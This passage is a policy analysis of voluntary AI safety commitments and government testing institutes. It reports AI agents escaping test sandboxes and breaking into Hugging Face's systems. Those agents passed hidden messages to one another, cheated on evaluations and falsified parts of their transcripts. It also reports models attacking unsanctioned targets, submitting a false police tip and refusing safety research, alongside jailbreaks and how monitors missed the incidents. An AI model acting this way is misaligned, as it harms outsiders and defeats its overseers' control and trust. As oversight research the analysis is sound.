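The companies promised in 2023 to report on significant public releases, so the dispute is about whether an experimental release counts as one. Google's reading would let a company delay its safety report for as long as it called a model experimental, even though the public could already use the model and be exposed to any dangers the report would have described. However, Google did publish its report, and the three-week delay was short.

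xAI's record is worse. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its draft framework committed it to sharing the results of its tests. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4 exceeded the limits on hacking ability in that draft. The final framework, which came out the following month, no longer contained those limits.

### What companies would have done anyway

A company can keep a promise by doing what it would have done anyway. All 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored had reported what their models could do, but such reports help sell the models, so the companies may well have published them without a promise. Nobody has compared companies that made these promises with similar companies that did not, so the effect of the promises is unknown.

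Suppose that among companies that signed, the share testing whether their AI models could help someone make biological weapons rose from 40% to 70% after signing. If the share among similar companies that never signed rose from 40% to 60% over the same period, because customers had begun to ask for the tests, the promise probably accounts for only 10 of the 30 percentage points.

Similar companies that did not sign are hard to find because nearly all the leading Western developers signed. Comparing early signers with later ones is also difficult, since the first to sign were probably the most willing. The seven companies that joined the White House commitments in July 2023 later scored 69% on average, and the eight that joined that September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the promises better. They recommend that future commitments require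 companies to report what they did to keep each promise, partly to show what they changed because of it.

The timing of the safety frameworks is some evidence that the promise to publish them had an effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the promise may have changed little for them. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the deadline or as the Paris summit opened. The promise almost certainly affected when they published, and perhaps whether they published at all. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed and had no framework in June 2026, but companies that did not want to write one were also less likely to sign. Mistral signed without publishing one.

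It is harder to say whether promises have led companies to hold models back. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which is generally critical of voluntary commitments, notes that several developers have delayed or restricted releases because of their own tests. Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. In 2026 the company kept it from the general public, and in June it released a version with more safeguards. The Seoul text calls for this. But a company would have strong reasons to be careful with such a model even without a promise, because its own customers run the software the model could attack.

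Promises can also have an effect when companies break them. Because OpenAI had published a number, Senator Brian Schatz could ask in his *Letter to OpenAI* whether the company was honouring its 20% pledge and, if not, what the true percentage was. Zhu could not have shown that companies had loosened their frameworks if the earlier versions had been private. A government that let the pledges lapse would need another way to make companies state their plans in advance.

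## Whether the commitments prevented failures in 2026

A company can keep a commitment and still harm people if the commitment requires too little. The 2026 incidents are a good test of whether the commitments were adequate because they happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that scored highest when Wang and colleagues checked how well companies had kept their 2023 commitments. Most of the harm came from tests and other internal work rather than from products customers were using.

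Incidents are better evidence of where commitments failed than of where they worked. If a commitment led a company to fix a fault before it did any damage, outsiders would probably never hear about it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It gave AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, the agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used flaws in the company's own systems to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most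 of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Many of the exercises may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. The attack could not have improved their scores, because they already had answers that OpenAI's grading program would have accepted. They wrongly believed that the program would also check how they had found those answers.

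In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet during training. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant the team's observations were, and the tests resumed after repairs. Agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, eight days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate. By then Hugging Face had contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and announced it publicly without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and disclosed the link the next day.

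OpenAI then invited outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Some agents risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the others.

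OpenAI (2026) first said the agents were after the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the grading worked. Hiding the solutions better would therefore probably not have prevented the attack. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which is a problem for anyone who relies on such records to check a model.

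### What OpenAI had promised

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangers such as hacking (2023) | OpenAI kept it. The break-in happened during such a test. |
| Protect unreleased model weights (2023) | OpenAI reported no theft, but agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. |
| Share information about risks (2023) | OpenAI disclosed its role a day after discovering it. It did not act in time on the warning signs from May. |
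| Report on significant public releases (2023) | The promise did not cover a research model. |
| Assess risks during training "as appropriate" (Seoul) | The wording is too vague to judge. |
| Hold back a model if safeguards cannot keep its risk below the company's threshold (Seoul) | OpenAI had not placed the research model at its highest threshold. |

A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Models at this level need safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, calls Astra the first model to receive that designation. The July agents had already exploited several unknown flaws at two companies, although they did so by pooling their work. A threshold applied to each agent separately could miss what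 hundreds of them can do together.

On the public evidence, OpenAI broke no clear promise. The promises mainly covered what a company should do before releasing a model, and this model caused the damage during a test.

Of the four jobs, finding the hazard went fairly well. OpenAI was testing for it, and its first statement cited an AISI evaluation showing that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, could sustain long hacking operations. OpenAI also had a partial remedy in software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags misbehaviour. It already used this software to monitor many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but had not switched it on for the July tests.

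OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. In a separate test, the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT made agents more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI had left many protections off to measure the models' full hacking ability. This is a good reason to remove safeguards that make a model refuse, but a weak reason to leave off a monitor that only observes the model.

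The main failure was therefore that OpenAI wasn't using a useful safeguard it already had, and nobody checked that the safeguards covered these tests. More public research on safeguards would probably have made little difference. A stricter promise to monitor internal tests as closely as products would have had a better chance, but somebody would still have had to act on the alert. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes an incident response plan under which OpenAI employees could raise concerns, but the warning signs in May did not lead to an adequate response.

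California's law already required OpenAI to publish a framework and follow it. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European requirements, commits it only to a risk assessment process that "may take place" throughout a model's life. Because this wording is so loose, the legal duty to follow the framework adds little.

A more specific duty to seal and monitor dangerous tests would probably have reduced the risk. The proposed SAFE AI Act would require a government test before a company uses a model internally, but it is less clear that this would have helped, because the agents first misbehaved during training. Government evaluators working inside OpenAI might have taken the May warnings more seriously, or they might have missed them too. California's lawsuit against the company may produce more evidence about who knew what.

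### Claude on real websites

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, Irregular, had left the connection open. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

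The search missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found it while collecting transcripts for METR to review, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). Preparing for the outside review therefore helped reveal the break-in before the review was complete. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

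On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a different set of problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had submitted sensitive forms, run commands on an outside server and accessed data without the required token or payment. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered these actions much less severe than the break-ins and described their real-world impact as minimal.

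In one incident, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

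The website's records showed the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned about it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's commitments barely covered such a case. They focus on the most advanced models and on severe dangers such as help with weapons, whereas this was a small model filling in a form. The most relevant commitment was to share information about risks. Anthropic did publish a report, brief the White House and notify the agencies, but it had never promised to tell affected people by a particular deadline, so it could leave the police uninformed for eleven weeks without breaking its commitments.

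Checking failed most clearly. Anthropic had worked hard on security since the spring, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, especially those that outside firms ran. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic could have prevented the false tip without a scientific breakthrough, by telling the model not to submit forms or by giving it saved copies of web pages.

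Whether a reporting deadline would have helped depends on when Anthropic noticed the tip, because a deadline that starts at discovery can shorten only the delay after that. The deadlines in the California and New York laws also apply only to critical incidents, and a false tip that ended up as spam would hardly qualify. A law could cover minor incidents too, but officials might then receive too many trivial reports. According to The Decoder, METR has suggested as a compromise that companies log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

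Moving the tests to a public institute would not have been enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a similar failure at AISI, which was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI reported this itself in August and has changed its practice. It had no product to sell, yet it underestimated the danger much as the companies did. Earlier public research into how to contain such tests might have helped AISI and both companies.

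### Repairs that no law required

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point out that OpenAI then delayed training runs, paused some training of models meant for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also began to require monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

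OpenAI had also acted on some problems before it knew about its part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after staff saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and then used those failures to develop new tests.

From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after another research model gained limited internet access. During the pause, it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but it was also part of what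 went wrong in July.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the newer containment measures. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

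OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power use them too. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. A safety case that OpenAI both writes and approves may still leave out risks the company has overlooked.

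eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that these measures require about 20% more computing during development. OpenAI's spending on them suggests that a public failure can lead a company to expect more benefit from safety, at least for a while.

Anthropic also paused its hacking evaluations and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. It resumed outside evaluations after asking testers to seal their systems by default, check that each exercise was solvable and monitor runs as they happened. In October it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". The August measures had focused on hacking tests, so they might not have covered a model browsing ordinary web pages.

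Anthropic has some evidence that its earlier safety work prevented worse failures. In April it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them, including opportunities to cheat. Later it deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems, while several publicly available Claude models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment, which Anthropic ran itself, shows that the checks were useful, but not that a public commitment caused Anthropic to make them.

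The companies can therefore correct themselves, and OpenAI's openness in July helped Anthropic find its own break-ins. But they made many of the most important changes only after their models had harmed outsiders, and OpenAI had to pause again two months after its first repairs. Public pressure also makes it difficult to call all this voluntary. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before company leaders met President Trump to sign the September accord. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI itself now asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control.

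### The dismissed researchers

A company is more likely to correct its mistakes if staff can report them and outsiders can check the fixes. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

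The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

These statements do not settle who is right. A company has to protect some secrets even from evaluators it trusts, and a researcher could break a reasonable rule while trying to make a model safer. But the dispute could make other employees more cautious with outside evaluators even if OpenAI applied its rules fairly.

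OpenAI allows outside investigations, though largely on its own terms. For the Hugging Face investigation, it set the dates that METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. OpenAI's response to the incident was outside the scope. METR took no payment, stands by its conclusions, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important without the report saying so. It also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

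In November, after the dismissals, OpenAI began placing assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest, discussions with employees and publication. OpenAI gave this considerable access voluntarily, which counts against the idea that it simply wants to keep evaluators away. The arrangement will face a harder test when an assessor wants to publish a finding that the company would rather keep private.

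More public research would not have resolved the dispute over the dismissals. A stricter promise might have helped if it had specified in advance what employees could tell an evaluator. It is unclear whether California's whistleblower protection would cover a conversation with a private body such as METR. A law could name a public inspector to whom employees may speak freely, including about trade secrets, so they would not have to rely on their employer's view of what an outsider needs to know.

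## What government institutes have found and what developers did about it

Government testers have found serious weaknesses in the safeguards of leading AI models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have repaired many of them. Most of the public evidence comes from AISI, which has tested models since November 2023, and from its American counterpart, then called CAISI. There is much less evidence that a public institute's finding has ever made a developer hold a model back.

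### How the institutes test a model

AISI and CAISI test closed models under voluntary agreements with the developers. The details vary, but a test of a model and its safeguards goes roughly like this:

1. The developer gives the testers an early version of the model and explains how its safeguards work.
2. The testers measure what the model can do with safeguards off, because a refusal could hide an ability that an attacker might later unlock.
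3. They switch the safeguards on and try to get past them. The most serious thing they can find is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many different harmful requests.
4. They read the transcripts to see how the model got its results. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so a good score may not mean that a model solved the problem as intended.
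5. They send the developer a detailed report on each weakness.
6. The developer repairs the safeguard, and the testers attack the new version.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such project, on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave AISI its internal rules on biological misuse, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and versions of its models with some protections removed. AISI could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations for danger. The two teams met about once a week from May 2025 until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

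Real attackers have none of this help, and OpenAI would normally ban them for trying. Generous access lets testers find more faults faster, but some of those faults would be very hard for an outsider to find.

The result also depends on how much computing power the testers let a model use. AISI found that raising the usual caps changed which tasks models could solve and how fast their abilities seemed to be growing, so a test with a low cap can fail to show that a model is dangerous.

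After testing, the developer gets a list of faults and an estimate of what the model can do, but no pass or fail mark. For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly with the government and the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### What the tests have found

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was the institute's first public summary of its tests, which by then covered more than 30 models. Models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time. In some areas, their abilities were doubling every eight months.

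AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete without help. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the time this length takes to double had fallen from eight months to under five by February 2026, and that the strongest models since then have improved even faster. Over two years, doubling every eight months turns a one-hour task into an eight-hour one, while doubling every five months turns it into a task of about 28 hours. AISI calls the set of tasks behind this trend narrow, so other kinds of hacking may be advancing at a different rate.

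The newest result comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. In an ordinary hacking exercise, the designers plant a weakness for the attacker to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has no planted weakness and that its design went through a security review. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, still broke in on all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

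Twelve successes in twelve attempts mean, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate under the same conditions is at least about 78%. It is harder to predict how the model would do against a real company, because no security team was watching the network, the testers had turned off the model's safeguards against hacking, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start.

AISI has also tested whether models attack targets that nobody told them to attack. This had already happened in its own laboratory during the July incident involving Claude Mythos 5. Across all models in that exercise, agents took unsanctioned action against real targets in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

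AISI's next such test put GPT-6 Astra through hacking exercises before OpenAI released it. This test was safer because other language models simulated everything around GPT-6 Astra, so nothing it did could reach the outside world. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model attacked forbidden targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that the real target relies on, in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, 2026). It invented fake identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

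AISI had turned off the classifiers, the separate AI filters that are supposed to block such actions, so that figure describes what the model tries to do without them. Users of the public version should see far fewer attacks. The model may also behave differently on the real internet than in a simulation.

AISI found that open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed ones after four to seven months, both on individual hacking tasks and in simulated networks. This puts a rough time limit on what a closed developer's safeguards can achieve, because they matter less once anyone can download a similar model. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that defenders will have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack because open models are also much cheaper to run and their safeguards are easy to bypass.

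On 3 September, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which also broke into Zero Energy. If open models continue to lag by the same amount, one could match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability between January and April 2027.

CAISI published assessments of Chinese open models before it stopped issuing such reports. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier across five domains, including hacking. In July, CAISI found that another Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

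A government planning its cyber defences might do better to use AISI's shorter estimate, since it is specific to hacking. The two institutes have also worked together. They tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024, and in July 2026 they found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models at hacking.

AISI also studies risks other than hacking. Its large experiments on how chatbots persuade people appeared in *Science* in December 2025. It has also tested whether Anthropic's models would sabotage research if used as assistants in an AI lab, for example by hiding small errors in the code that monitors other models. The testers found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. Both models could also tell a test from real use when asked, which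 makes the lack of confirmed sabotage less reassuring.

### What developers changed

The best-documented repair followed CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. In July 2025, CAISI found two new security flaws in it. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on any website where they had logged in.

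CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. It then combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried three times would succeed at least once about 88% of the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

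These flaws remained after OpenAI's own testing, which is good evidence that the government testers added something. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but it attacked the version OpenAI had already released. A single test before launch might well have missed these flaws.

In the project on biological misuse, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its rules, or trained its classifiers further. It also used AISI's universal jailbreaks to test its monitors. Towards the end of the project, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many alarms that would probably have got a real attacker banned.

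Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations so that the company's classifiers did not recognise them. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of patching that one method. It also patched several simpler weaknesses that the testers found before and after release.

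| Finding | What the developer did | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent (CAISI, 2025) | Fixed both within one business day | OpenAI |
| More than a dozen weaknesses in biological safeguards (AISI, 2025) | Changed the product, enforcement and classifier training | OpenAI |
| Universal jailbreak against Anthropic's classifiers (AISI and CAISI, 2025) | Redesigned the safeguards | Anthropic |
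| Attacks on real targets during a hacking test (AISI, 2026) | Planned clearer rules for monitoring and stopping outside tests | OpenAI |
| Attacks on forbidden targets in simulations (AISI, 2026) | Strengthened protections, perhaps for other reasons | OpenAI |

Most of the evidence about the companies' fixes comes from the companies themselves. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, agrees that both made "concrete security improvements" as a result of the testing, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the details. The companies and the government both have reason to present the partnership as a success. Still, the companies' accounts are more believable than general praise because the companies admitted to specific faults that outsiders would not otherwise have known about.

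The effect of AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra is much harder to trace. OpenAI says it strengthened the model's protections against harmful hacking, isolated the model more strictly and began to monitor everything it does, including its written reasoning. But after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI would probably have done most of this without AISI.

OpenAI also promised clearer conditions for stopping outside tests and clearer procedures for reporting incidents after AISI told it on 3 August that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had gone beyond the limits of a test. AISI's own mistake prompted OpenAI to act, although these plans are weaker evidence than completed changes would be.

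A developer's praise for an institute is even weaker evidence that it acted on the institute's findings. In a letter to MPs on 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), wrote that the company "greatly" values its work with AISI on the safety and security of its models, but she named no change that had come from that work.

There seems to be no public example of a developer delaying a release because of an institute's finding. When OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September, it was responding to its own researchers. A company might have postponed a launch to fix a fault that AISI had reported, but neither AISI nor any company has described such a case. In the United States, CAISI has agreements with companies to test new models before release. NIST expects these agreements to help it exchange information with the companies, encourage "voluntary product improvements"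 and show the government what the models can do, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Developers appear to act on public findings mainly when the fix costs them little. Changing a classifier costs far less than postponing a product, and OpenAI's customers would want it to close a hole that could let a stranger take over their accounts. In the earlier example of the five developers, these fixes are the safeguards that benefit the company adopting them, so it needs no promise or law to adopt them.

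The benefits also go mostly to the companies that cooperate. A patch to OpenAI's classifiers does not protect people who use another company's model, and the most useful details of an attack stay with the developer because publishing them would help criminals. OpenAI and Anthropic have published general lessons that rivals can copy. Even so, this kind of safety testing is closer to a club good, which benefits only members, than to the public good used to justify public research.

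The repairs are also temporary. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. Each round of testing can deter many attackers by making attacks slower and more expensive, but developers need new rounds as attack methods improve.

### Grants and work on remedies

Besides finding faults in existing safeguards, AISI funds outside researchers to look for better ones. Its largest funding programme is the Alignment Project, which supports research on making models do what people intend. In February 2026 it announced its first 60 projects and new partners, who brought the total funding to £27 million. If all of that went to those 60 projects, it would average £450,000 each.

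An earlier programme offered up to £200,000 per project for work on "systemic" safety, which concerns how society can withstand the effects of AI. AISI chose 20 recipients in April 2025. It has also offered bounties for new tests of dangerous abilities and paid the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about how soon AI might automate their work.

Much less is publicly known so far about the grants than about the testing. AISI's publications list includes the awards but no new safeguard credited to them. This is unsurprising for the Alignment Project, since ten months is a short time for this kind of research, but it means nobody can yet judge whether grants lead developers to change their models.

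AISI's own staff have produced more, including free software for running evaluations and for testing ways to control untrustworthy AI agents. These tools are public goods because any developer, university or foreign government can use them.

AISI has also studied a possible way to make biological models less dangerous, which is to filter hazardous material out of the data before training. This is attractive for open-weight models, because a user who downloads one can remove a filter added after training but cannot easily restore knowledge the model never learned. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the data worked on open models of proteins and affected little else. But a skilled user might be able to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new data.

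### The letter to the prime minister

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Faisal (2026) reports the statement in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. The warning about the "significant limitations" of current safety methods, which The Straits Times quoted, comes from the same letter.

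Their main worry is that AI companies increasingly use AI to build the next models. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. If this continues, development could speed up just as people become less able to monitor it. De Zoete and Burnikell believe AI could advance faster than the ability to control it, but describe themselves as "highly uncertain".

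As a research institute, AISI has some interest in stressing how much research remains. But its assessment is hard to dismiss as a plea for money, because it implies that AISI's own work has not solved the problem either.

The letter is about capable models that pursue something their developers did not intend. Most of the repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2025 dealt mainly with people misusing a model, and testers could show the developer exactly where a filter had failed. More testing might reveal that a model is pursuing something unintended, but nobody knows how to pinpoint the cause or dependably remove the behaviour.

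This counts against replacing company commitments with public research, at least for now, because public research can't provide remedies that researchers haven't found. It is also a problem for the commitments themselves, since a company can't keep a promise to install adequate safeguards if none exist. The company can still decline to train or release the model, as the Seoul signatories promised. That promise matters most where the science is weakest, but several companies have since loosened it.

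The same gap is a strong reason to spend more on research, because a dependable way to make models do what people intend would be worth far more than another patched filter. But governments cannot know when researchers will find one, so they need other protection in the meantime.

The letter quickly influenced the British government. Burnham published it the next day, when he set out his four principles to MPs. He wants to turn them into an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that he offered AI companies independent evaluations by AISI and asked them to work with it on new international standards. AISI is due to publish details of the standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

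## Money, access and independence of government institutes

The quality of the independent evaluations Burnham offers depends on the institute that carries them out. To take over work that companies have promised to do, AISI or CAISSI would need money to hire people who understand frontier models, access to those models, and the freedom to report results that a company or a minister dislikes. AISI has far more money than CAISSI and publishes far more, but neither has a legal right to see a closed model before its release.

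### Two very different budgets

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about 0.5% of the $1.85 billion that its parent agency, NIST, received, according to a letter to Congress from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other organisations. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025), a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the centre from April 2024 to January 2025, recalls that it began on "couch change" left in the Commerce Department's budget.

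AISI's budget is about eight times as large. Britain's science ministry at the time, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £66 million in the 2025/26 financial year and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough to "maintain current operations". £60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which puts £120 million at $161 million. The plan didn't allow for growth, although the models AISI tests were improving quickly.

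In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million to AISI's budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the period this money covers. If AISI receives it over the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, its budget rises from £60 million to £100 million a year, about 13 times CAISI's. If AISI receives it all in one year, its budget is £180 million that year and then returns to £60 million.

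According to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), the £120 million was part of a package of more than £700 million. Much of the rest pays for defences against AI or supports British technology firms. For example, a new £40 million National Agentic Security Unit will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls, and £70 million will pay for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. These defences could protect people whatever developers promise, but they do little to show whether a particular model is safe to release.

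Even the larger British budget is small compared with a developer's spending. Anthropic's costs in 2025 were about $12.6 billion, or $35 million a day, judging by its revenue and operating loss. CAISI's yearly budget would have covered about seven hours of those costs, and AISI's £60 million would have covered a little over two days. The $12.6 billion includes all of Anthropic's costs, and figures for developers' spending on safety alone are hard to find. But if Anthropic had spent 1% of the total on safety, that would have been $126 million, more than the two institutes' yearly budgets combined.

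A tester doesn't need to match a developer's budget, because attacking a model costs much less than building one. In AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, the fastest break-in used about $50 of computing. Skilled people are a bigger expense. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July that the experts CAISSI needs could easily earn more at a company. He wants to recruit them for limited periods in government, or "tours of duty".

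If each expert costs $400,000 a year, including overheads, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 25 people, with nothing left for computing. Those people would have to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, foreign models and testing standards. On the same assumption, AISI could employ about 200 people.

Research on remedies costs more than testing. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method makes a large model more trustworthy may have to train that model several times. The money now available could pay for good public testing, at least in Britain, but not for enough safety research to replace what developers do on their own models.

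### The bill to fund the American centre

Representative Obernolte, who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, has a separate bill, H.R. 9363, to establish the American centre in law. It would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

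Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but wanted to settle it later so that a dispute over money would not delay the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million.

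On 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Obernolte told Kratsios that CAISSI would probably need close to $100 million a year. Kratsios agreed that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" but did not endorse a figure. With $100 million a year, CAISSI would have slightly more than AISI had before the October increase.

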